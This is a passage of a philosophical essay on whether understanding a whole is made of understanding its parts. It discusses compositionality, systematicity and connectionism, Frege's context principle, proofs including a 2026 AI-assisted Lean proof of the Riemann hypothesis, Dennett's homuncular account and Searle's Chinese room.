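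Pagin and Westerståhl also question the assumption that a new sentence has a meaning before anybody uses it. Perhaps speakers give it one on the spot. That sounds far-fetched, but one can't refute it by noting that the sentence seemed meaningful when it turned up. They find better evidence in agreement between people. Listeners who discuss a news broadcast have nearly always understood its sentences in the same way, far more often than they would by chance. This needs an explanation whether or not the sentences already had meanings, and a shared procedure for working out meanings is a natural one. But that procedure might use more than the parts of a sentence and the way they are combined.

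### Following a game of chess

The opening of a chess game shows, step by step, how readers get to a move that the symbols alone don't fix:

1. e4 e5
2. Nf3 Nc6
3. Bb5

Letters from "a" to "h" stand for the columns of the board and numbers for the rows. "B" stands for a bishop, so "Bb5" records that a bishop moved to the square b5. To find out whose bishop it was and where it came from, the reader has to follow the game:

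- White moves first, so the first entry on each line is White's. The bishop is therefore white.
- White's bishops start on c1 and f1. A bishop never leaves squares of its own colour, b5 is a light square, and only the bishop on f1 stands on a light square.
- The pawn in front of White's king has already moved to e4, which opened the diagonal from f1 to b5. So the bishop moved from f1.

In a different game, "Bb5" might record a black bishop moving from d7. But anyone who can follow "Bb5" and "Nc6" can also follow "Bc6" and "Nb5", so readers' understanding is systematic as well as productive.

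Szabó, who devised the example for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that both ways of preserving compositionality have drawbacks. If "B" picks out a particular bishop in context, its meaning becomes much more complicated, since it has to cover everything the reader did in the three steps above. If the line means only that some bishop moved to b5, it means much less than readers learn from it. The argument from productivity is then weaker, because readers who follow a new game work out more than the notation means.

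Understanding the parts can be necessary for understanding the whole but not sufficient. The reader of "Bb5" also relies on the starting position, the order of play and the earlier lines. Hearers may rely on similar things when the meanings of ordinary words change with context. Szabó concludes that productivity supports at best the cautious claim that, by and large, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its simple parts, some familiar pattern for arranging them and, perhaps, predictable features of the situation.

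### Sentences that come in families

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, put forward an argument that doesn't depend on new sentences at all. They imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John". The argument from systematicity takes this as its starting point:

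1. Whoever understands "The soup is hot" and "The tea is cold" can also understand "The soup is cold" and "The tea is hot".
2. So understanding the original pair must put a speaker in a position to work out the other two.
3. The best explanation is that understanding a sentence involves grasping its parts and its structure, which the speaker can then use again.
4. So the meanings of the parts and the structure determine the meanings of the rearranged sentences.

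This bears more directly on the constitution version than the argument from productivity does, because it suggests that understanding a sentence includes understanding its parts. But it doesn't suggest that understanding a sentence is nothing more than that. It is also only weak evidence about processing, since it concerns what speakers are able to understand, not what they do each time they hear a sentence.

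The argument also has a gap. The sentences about the soup and the tea contain four phrases, and the argument shows at most that all four together determine what "The soup is cold" means. It doesn't follow that "the soup" and "is cold" are enough by themselves.

A bigger problem is that the starting point may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that many people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" would be puzzled by "within a watch" and "without an hour". Szabó raises a similar doubt about "red car" and "tall building". Understanding "red building" may require knowing which parts of a building need to be red, and understanding "tall car" may require knowing how to compare the heights of cars. It isn't obvious that a person must know either of these things to understand the original phrases.

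One could reply that "within a watch" has no meaning, so nobody fails to understand it. Pagin and Westerståhl observe that we could give the same reply whenever a rearrangement makes no sense to us. If we always concluded that the expression was meaningless, we could never discover that our understanding was not fully systematic.

In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) makes the most sustained case that language isn't systematic. He notes that claims about swapping words only make sense for words of the same kind, since nobody expects a noun to replace a verb. But words of the same kind often can't replace each other. We say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", "The basket is full" but not "John is fond", and "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book".

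The natural way to preserve systematicity is to divide words into finer kinds. Johnson answers with the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook". If Mary boils the meat, we can say "The meat boiled", but "Mary boiled" means something else. If Mary eats the meat, we can say "Mary ate", but not "The meat ate". With "cook" we can say both. We would therefore have to put the three verbs in three separate kinds, which would not explain why "cook" behaves partly like "boil" and partly like "eat". Linguists do better with two overlapping kinds that both include "cook". And if we define a kind as a set of words that can replace each other everywhere, then language is systematic by definition and there is nothing left to explain.

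Johnson's argument weakens claims about understanding less than it weakens claims about grammar. He deliberately asks whether sentences are grammatical, and he admits that some ungrammatical sentences have a clear meaning. For example, any English speaker can tell what "Alice described Martha the book" is meant to convey. If anything, this suggests that people can combine words beyond what the grammar allows. The pairs about watches and buildings are more troubling, because there the doubt is about understanding itself.

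Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that it is uncertain exactly how systematic languages are. In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa (2020) reads them as needing to explain only why people are as systematic as they are. That seems reasonable, because the phrase-book learner would be far less systematic than any real speaker, even if Johnson is right about every verb.

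### From sentences to thoughts

Fodor and Pylyshyn were mainly interested in thought. They assumed that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. If so, nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. The best explanation, they argued, is that the mental representations behind these thoughts are made of the same parts, which means that people have a language of thought.

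Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, warns against assuming too easily that, because we speak a systematic language, we think in something like one. Other critics suggest that thought is systematic only because people pick up the pattern from their language. Aizawa replies that this leaves too much unexplained. Each new verb a child learns makes many new sentences available. If thoughts had no parts to recombine, it would be unclear how the child could think what all those sentences express.

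Fodor and Pylyshyn turned the argument against connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. They considered a network that represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three features: John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. This works until the network has to represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". It then switches on the same six features as it would for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so nothing records who loves whom. One could add a feature for being the one who loves Mary, another for being the one who hates Sally, and so on, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

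They accepted that a network could represent structure by running a system of symbols, much as a computer's circuits do. But they argued that the system of symbols would then explain how we think, and the network would explain only how the brain runs that system. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks fail to explain systematic thought, or the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought and so aren't an alternative to one.

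Connectionists answered quickly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so the main disagreement couldn't be about whether representations have structure. Paul Smolensky proposed networks that represent structured thoughts as vectors (lists of numbers). Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that this showed only that a systematic network is possible. One can wire a network so that it can represent John loving Mary only if it can represent Mary loving John, but one can just as easily wire it so that the first ability goes with the ability to represent something unrelated. Connectionism as such, they argued, gives no reason to expect the pattern we actually find.

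Aizawa found that the same objection applies to the language of thought. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped. Each sentence gets its meaning from its symbols and their arrangement, so the machine's representations are compositional, but they aren't systematic. To get systematicity, we have to add that the grammar lets any name go in either place.

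He compares this addition to one made by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun, and Ptolemy could account for this only by assuming that their motions were tied to the Sun's. Copernicus did not need this assumption, because in his system both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit.

A defender of the language of thought could say that the machine is contrived, and that a grammar without such arbitrary gaps is simpler. This is a fair answer, but it means that the simplicity of the grammar, not composition alone, explains why thought is systematic. Aizawa himself thinks the language of thought has something in its favour here, because it gives a single explanation for two facts that could have been independent. Certain thoughts go together, and the thoughts that go together are about the same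 things.

The chess notation and Aizawa's machine show that composition and systematicity can each occur without the other. Readers understand chess notation systematically even though they can't rely on the parts alone, and the machine composes its sentences without being systematic. Eponon and colleagues extend Aizawa's point to today's language models, and compare techniques such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, to Ptolemy's additions. Even if they are right, their point is about what a network's design guarantees, and we can learn what a trained network does only by testing it.

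### Mistakes that children don't seem to make

Del Pinal agrees that productivity and systematicity don't settle whether meaning is compositional, because theories that aren't compositional can explain them too. "It is raining" usually conveys that it is raining in a particular place, though none of its words seems to stand for the place. Perhaps our rules for interpreting sentences can draw on the location directly. Hearers would still understand new sentences, because they generally know which location is relevant. Or perhaps the rules can draw on general beliefs, which would explain why "black cat" suggests bad luck to some people although neither "black" nor "cat" does.

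Del Pinal proposes to decide between these theories by asking how children would learn under each. Suppose a child knows the words "gray" and "shark" and has heard "gray shark" only about sharks in the sea. If the child's mind allows rules that mention places, the child could reasonably guess that a colour word with the name of a fish means "having that colour when underwater". The child would then misunderstand "red fish" and every other phrase of this kind. Similarly, a child might take "John is silly" to mean that John is silly at home, or "strong cat" to mean a strong, mean cat. Del Pinal says that children go through no such stages. He concludes that they never consider such rules, because an innate constraint limits them to combining the meanings of the parts according to the structure.

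A critic might ask why a child whose mind obeys this constraint couldn't make the same mistakes by misunderstanding a word. Del Pinal replies that a child who thinks cats are mean if they are strong will make mistakes about cats, but not about strong students and strong horses. Another critic might suggest that children combine the parts only at first, and stop when the evidence demands it. Del Pinal answers that if stopping takes a lot of evidence, children will never stop, since they can usually explain an odd remark in some other way. If it takes only a little, they should make the strange mistakes after all.

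I would put less weight on the missing mistakes than he does.

Del Pinal infers that children don't make such mistakes from the general course of early language learning, not from a study designed to find them. A child who thinks that "gray shark" means "gray when underwater" will use the phrase correctly almost every time. Del Pinal points this out to explain why the child would take so long to correct the mistake, but it would also make the mistake hard for parents and researchers to notice. He also grants that children might learn the constraint instead of being born with it.

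His conclusion also covers only the step at which the meanings of the words combine. He allows context to adjust each word's meaning before then, so a hearer may still use knowledge of the place to understand "It is raining". If he is right, his conclusion supports the processing version for that step, but it doesn't show that people can get what they understand from the ordinary meanings of the words alone.

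### Keeping up with speech

Another reason to expect composition is that people interpret speech more or less as they hear it. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that a procedure can explain this speed only if it reaches the right meaning in few steps.

Compositionality alone doesn't ensure that. Suppose we add a sign to arithmetic that takes two numbers and gives the number of primes between them. The parts still determine the value of the whole, but for large numbers that value could take a very long time to work out. Pagin's argument therefore needs the stronger condition that the operation on meanings for each grammar rule is polynomial, which here means that it is given by a fixed formula built from a stock of basic operations. The hearer can then interpret each word and each rule once, with no further calculation. If adding and multiplying count as basic, "((2 + 3) × 4)" takes five steps,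 one for each of the three numerals and two signs.

Pagin has shown that, under certain conditions, theories of this kind let sentences be interpreted in the fewest possible steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those conditions tend to be unrealistic for natural languages, though they may be useful as idealisations. Even if working out a sentence's meaning from its parts takes few steps, people may not always do it, because remembering the meaning can take fewer. A listener who remembers what "better late than never" means can retrieve it in one step, while working it out takes at least one step for each of its four words.

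## Arguments that the whole is understood first

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege told his readers never to ask what a word means in isolation, but only what it means in a sentence. Philosophers call this the context principle. It suggests that people understand sentences before words, while the argument from productivity, which started with Frege's own remark about new sentences, makes the opposite order seem natural. Others have made claims like Frege's about conversations, books, fields of study and mathematical proofs.

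### Frege's context principle

Frege needed the context principle to explain numbers. Nobody can see or picture the number four, so he thought we could not explain the word "four" by asking what it stands for on its own. He suggested asking instead what makes whole sentences about numbers true, and he introduced this method with the directions of lines. "The direction of line *a* is the same as the direction of line *b*" is true exactly when *a* and *b* are parallel. People can tell that two lines are parallel before they have any idea of a direction, so this sentence can give them their first understanding of the word "direction".

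Numbers work the same way. "There are as many knives as plates" is true exactly when the knives and plates pair off with none left over. A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate and has no knives left over can know the sentence is true without counting either.

Frege noticed that the sentence about parallel lines doesn't settle whether England is the direction of the Earth's axis. Nobody thinks it is, but the explanation covers only sentences with "the direction of" on both sides of "is", so it can't rule this out. Frege therefore defined directions outright, as collections of parallel lines. If he was right to worry, understanding some of the sentences in which a word occurs may not be enough to understand the word.

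The usual reply to the context principle is that it is compatible with compositionality, because determination can run in both directions. The numbers 5 and 2 determine their sum, 7, and their difference, 3, but the sum and difference also determine the numbers, since half of 7 + 3 is 5 and half of 7 − 3 is 2. Similarly, the words and the grammar may fix what each sentence means while the sentences in which a word occurs fix what the word means. Lappin and Zadrozny's construction is an example, because it is compositional even though it assigns meanings to words based on what happens when speakers swap them in larger expressions.

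There is a conflict only if one side gives priority to words or to sentences, for example by holding that words have their meanings *because* sentences have theirs. The equation for compositionality gives priority to neither, but the hypothesis about understanding, on which we understand sentences by way of *simpler* understanding, gives it to words. Suppose that understanding "direction" is nothing but being able to understand sentences that contain the word. Then it is circular to say that people understand those sentences by understanding the word, and understanding the word isn't simpler than understanding the sentences.

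The circle is less worrying once we allow for time. A child picks up "direction" from a few sentences about lines and arrows, and later uses it to work out "The wind changed direction twice before lunch". The child learns the word after the old sentences but before understanding the new one. Dummett read Frege in much this way, with the sentence coming first when we explain what it is for a word to have a sense, and the word coming first when we recognise the sense of a particular sentence. The context principle is then a problem for a learning version on which children must understand single words before any sentence, but not for the processing version.

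### Cutting the grass and painting the leaves

If you ask someone to cut the grass and they stab it with a knife, or to cut a cake and they run a lawnmower over it, they haven't done what you asked. The philosopher John Searle used these cases to argue that what counts as cutting depends on a background of practices that the word "cut" doesn't specify.

In an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, the same sentence about the same painted leaves is true on one occasion and false on another. Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves ought to be green, so she paints them and says "The leaves are green", which is true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia says "The leaves are green" again, and this time it is false.

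The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers cases like Searle's by separating two kinds of meaning. An expression's standing meaning is its conventional meaning, which competent speakers know. Its occasion meaning is what it means on a particular use, which hearers work out partly from context. We can then apply the principle of compositionality to the occasion meanings that expressions have in a single context.

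To refute this version of the principle, one has to show that a sentence means different things in different contexts while all its parts keep the same occasion meanings. The usual examples don't show that the parts' meanings stay the same. When Pia has just painted the leaves, "green" may mean having a green surface. When she talks to the botanist, it may mean being green from the leaf's own pigment. The painted leaves have only the first property. The rule that applies "green" to "the leaves" is the same both times, so the meanings of the parts still determine the meaning of the whole. Szabó has proposed that adjectives like this one leave open which part of a thing must have the colour, and that the conversation fills that in.

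This reply can seem too easy, because whenever the meaning of a whole sentence shifts, a defender can say that one of its words must have shifted too. For "It is raining", the defender even has to suppose that the sentence has an unspoken part that stands for the place where it is raining.

The encyclopedia also describes semantic minimalists, who think that only a few words, such as pronouns, "here" and "now", depend on context. A minimalist can say that "cut" contributes the same meaning to both of Searle's requests. On this view, someone who slices through the lawn with a knife has cut the grass, and we know from our knowledge of lawns that this isn't what the speaker wanted.

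Both replies keep meaning compositional, but under either one the botanist needs more than the words and the grammar to understand what Pia is saying. If the meaning of "green" shifts, the botanist has to consider the purpose of the call to find out what the word contributes, and neither the word nor the grammar gives that purpose. If it doesn't shift, the botanist can get the literal meaning from the words alone but still has to work out whether the leaves are any use for chemistry.

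Knowing why somebody has phoned is different from understanding their sentence, so this is not yet a case of understanding the whole first. It would be one if the botanist first guessed Pia's overall message and then chose the sense of "green" to fit it. Experiments in which people read a sentence as part of a longer story can test whether anyone does this.

Defenders of the hypothesis can also include a grasp of the situation among the simpler things from which understanding comes. That is reasonable if they specify which features of the situation matter, as Szabó does in his proposal about colours. If the situation can include anything the hearer knows, the hypothesis is almost trivial, because nearly any source of understanding would fit it.

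### The first sentence of a novel

Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* opens by declaring that everybody knows a rich single man must want a wife. Readers who stop there may take this seriously. Within a few pages, Mrs Bennet is planning to marry one of her five daughters to a rich man who has just rented a house nearby. Readers can then see that the opening sentence was a joke, because the families with daughters are the ones who want the marriages. Readers need the rest of the book to understand that sentence, but the rest of the book is made of sentences that also depend on the whole for their meaning.

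Theorists of interpretation use the term "hermeneutic circle" for the idea that we understand the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian who lectured on interpretation in the early nineteenth century, recommended getting round this circle by reading a text once quickly for an overview and then again carefully.

His advice suggests the standard reply that the circle is harmless because understanding comes in degrees. A rough understanding of the sentences gives us a rough idea of the book, and that idea improves our understanding of the sentences. We don't have to understand either the whole or the parts completely before starting on the other.

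This helps, but it rules out any account of processing in which understanding flows only from sentences to book. Readers also don't build their first idea of the whole from sentences alone. They may know from the cover that the book is a comedy, and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that we always bring such expectations to a text and let it correct them.

The constitution version does better, because the hermeneutic circle gives no reason to think that the finished understanding includes anything besides a proper understanding of the sentences and their connections. But properly understanding the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* includes seeing that Mrs Bennet's behaviour makes it look ridiculous. The parts of the finished understanding are then no longer much simpler than the whole.

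### Knowing about Marathon

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that the whole also comes first in the study of a subject. On her view, understanding is primarily a grasp of a fairly comprehensive body of information, and we understand a single fact through its place in that body. One of her examples is the fact that Athens defeated Persia at Marathon. A child can understand that sentence and know that it is true, but to understand the fact in Elgin's sense, the child would need to see how it fits with much else about the Greeks and the Persians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar reading of Plato by Julia Annas, on which the highest kind of knowledge is a systematic understanding rather than a stock of separate truths.

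On reductive accounts, the whole does not have this priority. In the simplest version, understanding a subject is knowing enough truths about it, but a student who has memorised the textbook could know those truths without understanding the subject. A better version requires that we also know what depends on what. John Greco and Stephen Grimm are among the philosophers who think that understanding something means grasping dependence relations, of which cause and effect is the main kind.

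Suppose a shop sign has fallen into the street. Damp air rusted the bolts, the rust weakened them, and the weakened bolts gave way. On the reductive account, somebody who knows these three dependencies has the parts of an explanation. But a student might learn each one on a different day and still not think of the damp when asked why the sign fell. The student is like Jones, who knew about his deposits and withdrawals but hadn't worked out his balance.

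The reductionist can say that the student is missing a fourth piece of knowledge, that the fall depended on the damp. That answers this question, but there are endless others, such as whether the sign would have fallen in a desert or if the bolts had been made of stainless steel. The encyclopedia quotes Robert Nozick's remark that understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility", among things that might have happened but didn't. It is more natural to say that someone who understands why the sign fell can work out the answers than to list each answer as a separate item of knowledge. The disagreement with Elgin is then about whether this ability comes from the separate pieces or only from having put them together.

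Elgin also objects that understanding can rely on falsehoods. Physicists understand gases partly through a model in which molecules take up no room and don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real molecules. Since nobody can know something false, she argues, understanding gases can't be just a collection of things that physicists know. The reductionist can answer that physicists do know that real gases behave almost as the model predicts at low pressures. This seems a fair answer, though it makes the model a tool for reaching the understanding rather than part of it.

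Dependence accounts at least specify which connections count. Without that, the hypothesis would be trivial for subject matters. These accounts also leave open that the hypothesis is false, which it is if a person can know every dependency in a subject and still not understand it.

### Checking a proof

Mathematical proofs are a good place to look for cases where someone understands each part but not the whole, because a proof can set out all its steps and show which depend on which. In *Science and Method* (1908), Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof consists in checking in turn that each step follows the rules. He thought that this satisfies some people, but that most also want to know why the steps come in this order and not another. Elsewhere he compared someone who only checks the steps to a spectator at a chess game who can confirm that every move is legal without knowing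 what the players are trying to do.

A small example shows what he had in mind. If you add up the first $n$ odd numbers, you always get $n^2$. For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which is $3^2$. Here is a proof:

1. For $n = 1$ the sum is 1, which is $1^2$.
2. Suppose that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The next odd number is $2n + 1$.
3. Adding it gives $n^2 + 2n + 1$, which equals $(n + 1)^2$.
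4. So if the claim holds for one number it holds for the next, and since it holds for 1, it holds for all of them.

A student can check every line of a proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ and still find the result mysterious. A square with $n$ rows of $n$ dots becomes the next larger square if we add a column of $n$ dots on the right, a row of $n$ dots at the bottom, and one dot in the corner. That makes $2n + 1$ new dots, so the step $n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)^2$ describes adding a layer to the square. The student now sees what this step does, without having learned a new step of the proof.

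### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians faced the same problem on a very large scale. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

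According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran his own checks, which finished the next day without errors. One used a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

The theorem is proved, but mathematicians admit they understand little of the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were and put this one last. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected the digestion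 to take some time. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable. The version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to about 60,000 pages.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had already described the difference two months earlier, when OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use again. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a long and complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. They apply this distinction to the new proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where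 they also deny that a machine-checked answer alone solves a mathematical problem. One can accept the distinction without accepting that claim.

The Riemann proof differs slightly from Poincaré's case, in which the dissatisfied reader had gone through every step. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, so mathematicians may be missing many of the steps as well as a view of the whole. Buzzard's remark therefore shows that a proof can exist, and be certain, before anyone understands it, but not that a person could grasp all the steps and still not understand the proof.

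The guides that appeared over the next two weeks come closer to the opposite case, in which people see how the large pieces fit together before they understand all the pieces. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and sums it up in three stages:

1. An estimate shows that a certain sum over prime numbers stays below a limit throughout certain ranges.
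2. If the function had a zero to the right of a particular line, the sum would break through that limit. So there are no zeros there.
3. Zeros on one side of the line have mirror images on the other, so there are none to the left either. (The hypothesis sets aside some "trivial" zeros, whose positions mathematicians already knew.)

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft he wrote with help from AI models, reduces the key estimate to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a short derivation. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) leaves a needed arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of these guides can follow how the last two stages use the estimate without understanding why it is true.

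De Toffoli and Duede mention an older example in which the idea came before all the steps of the proof. William Thurston had a major insight about a large class of three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that work of this kind could block progress instead of inspiring it.

### One more part

An obvious answer to Poincaré is that the hypothesis covers both the parts and how they combine. His reader, who has checked the steps but doesn't see why they come in that order, lacks the second. On this view, the reader is missing just one more part, a grasp of how the steps relate.

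However, anyone who has checked the proof about odd numbers already knows, in one sense, how the steps relate, since they know that step 3 relies on step 2 and that step 4 relies on steps 1 and 3. If "how the steps relate" means only this, Poincaré's reader knows all the parts and how they combine but doesn't understand the proof, so the constitution version is false for proofs. If it means whatever separates readers who understand from readers who don't, the hypothesis is trivially true.

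Adding the missing part as another statement doesn't help either. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, and so on for ever. Likewise, a student could memorise the sentence "Step 3 wraps a layer around the square" and understand no more than before.

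A more promising approach is to treat the missing part as an ability, and to say which ability without using the word "understand". For the proof about odd numbers, it might be the ability to extend the idea to even numbers. A student who has seen the picture can start with two dots side by side and wrap a layer of four dots around them, then a layer of six, making rectangles of 2 by 3 and 3 by 4. So the first $n$ even numbers add up to $n(n + 1)$. A student who has only checked the four steps may not know where to begin.

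The hypothesis might be that anyone who can follow a proof's steps and carry its idea over to new cases understands the proof. This would be testable, because teachers could check for the second ability, and a student who could do both but had no idea why the theorem was true would count against it. But the hypothesis also says that the parts are simpler than the whole, and it is doubtful that carrying the idea over is simpler than understanding the proof. Many mathematicians would say that this ability is most of what understanding the proof is.

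## Whether something that understands can be made of parts that understand less

Proofs and novels have parts, and so do the people who understand them. A brain consists of billions of cells, and presumably none of them understands English. According to the make-up version of the hypothesis, anything that understands consists of simpler things that understand less. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was the best-known defender of this idea.

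### Dividing up the little man

If we explain how people understand questions by supposing that something inside their heads understands the questions, we then have to explain how that thing understands them. Philosophers call this inner understander a homunculus, Latin for "little man". If it needs another homunculus inside its own head, the explanation never ends.

Dennett's solution was to keep the little men but give each of them only part of the job. He described it in his 1978 book *Brainstorms* and quoted that passage in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. The programmer describes each subsystem as if it were a person with a job, then divides it into less clever subsystems, until the remaining jobs are as simple as picking the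 larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

Suppose the question is "Which is larger, 47 or 52?" One could divide the work like this:

1. One part finds the two numbers in the sentence, another picks the larger, and another prints it.
2. The part that picks the larger number compares the first digits, 4 and 5. It would need the second digits only if the first ones were equal.
3. To compare 4 and 5, a machine puts four beads in one tray and five in another. A lever removes one bead from each tray at a time. After four pulls the first tray is empty and the second isn't, so 5 is larger, and the answer is 52.

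The lever doesn't need to know what a number is, or that anybody has asked a question.

Two features of this procedure make the regress finite. Each part is less clever than the whole, so no part already has the ability we want to explain. And the division ends in mechanisms that require no cleverness at all, so no further little men are needed to explain them. The second feature is necessary because cleverness could keep decreasing without ever reaching zero.

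We know that a working computer program has such a bottom level because it runs on circuits. For people, Dennett's proposal is a bet that scientists can continue the division down to the brain's cells. The division also explains only how a system produces its answers, not whether the system understands anything.

### Sorta understanding

In his 2012 Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett took up that question through the work of the mathematician Alan Turing. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people who calculated tables for navigation and gunnery. Turing took their work as his model and broke each step into simpler ones. A person may find it hard to tell a row of eleven nines from a row of ten at a glance, but can do it by making many small comparisons. Turing continued until the steps required no knowledge of arithmetic.

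Dennett uses "competence without comprehension" for abilities that don't depend on understanding. In an interview with Big Think, he argued that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not their source. We usually assume the reverse, which is why we send children to school to understand things and look down on rote learning.

Dennett uses the word "sorta" to describe intermediate levels of understanding. A computer's processor doesn't know what arithmetic is, but it reliably carries out a program's instructions to add, so it sorta understands addition. The operating system sorta understands that it is checking for errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Engineers can use whatever works at one level as a smarter building block for the next. Dennett thinks they will eventually reach things that deserve to be called comprehending, but that true comprehension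 doesn't begin at any precise level. He thinks the same applies to people. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett himself sorta understood Einstein's equation E = mc².

Even if there is no sharp line, the lower levels may have no understanding. There is no exact point at which a plain becomes a hill, but that doesn't make flat ground a very low hill. If sorta understanding is a kind of understanding, then the chess program's understanding is made of simpler understanding for many levels down. If it isn't, Dennett's proposal is that understanding is made of competence. Either way, the tray and the lever understand nothing, so understanding can't be made of simpler understanding all the way down.

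Dennett also considers the objection that the machine's competence may really come from the comprehension of Turing and later programmers, who understood what they were doing. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Dennett quotes, doubted that natural selection alone could produce algorithms able to judge whether other algorithms are valid, as we seem to do. Dennett replies that evolution produces things that can themselves redesign and select, and that Turing saw no contradiction in a machine that changes its own rules by learning. This shows how comprehension might arise without a designer who already has it, but not that it did.

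### What Dennett withdrew

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett still called his 1978 proposal basically right, but he rejected two of its terms, "committee" and "machine". A committee suggests a cooperative bureaucracy in which every member reports to a superior. That described the programs of the time well, but he had come to think it described brains poorly.

A computer supplies every circuit with electricity however well it works, but Dennett came to think that brain cells have to compete for energy and raw materials. The cells that win are those that connect more effectively and gain more influence over what the brain does. On this view, he had ended the regress at least one step too early. In Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he says that a single neuron is better seen as a little agent with some purposes of its own, though ultimately it is still a machine.

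This doesn't mean that neurons understand what we understand, or that they are conscious. Dennett joked that if they were, so was athlete's foot, since neurons are cells similar to yeasts and fungi. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* he still argued that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a desktop or a laptop.

The change affects how the parts combine. In the 1978 picture, each part's job is a piece of the whole job, so a flow chart can show how simple abilities add up to a complex one. A neuron competing for influence isn't doing a small piece of understanding English. Its contribution depends on which cells it connects with and which of them win. Dennett could describe this kind of organisation, but he couldn't yet explain how it produces understanding. He compared Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church to a termite castle, which millions of termites build without a leader.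 Gaudí knew what he was doing and gave orders, but Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that Gaudí's brain was more like the termite colony than we might expect. He said that he and others were still working on how clueless neurons could make up a Gaudí.

### The Chinese room

John Searle, whose examples of cutting grass and cake came up earlier, thought that no amount of this kind of building would produce understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he criticized a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. We would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had stored information about restaurants.

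Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching shapes in one batch with shapes in another and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

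Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees: he understood stories in English, French stories less well and German ones less well still. But he held that the computer's understanding is zero, like that of his car or his adding machine. He thought we speak metaphorically when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that we do so because our tools extend our own purposes. He would presumably have said the same about a processor that "sorta" understands addition.

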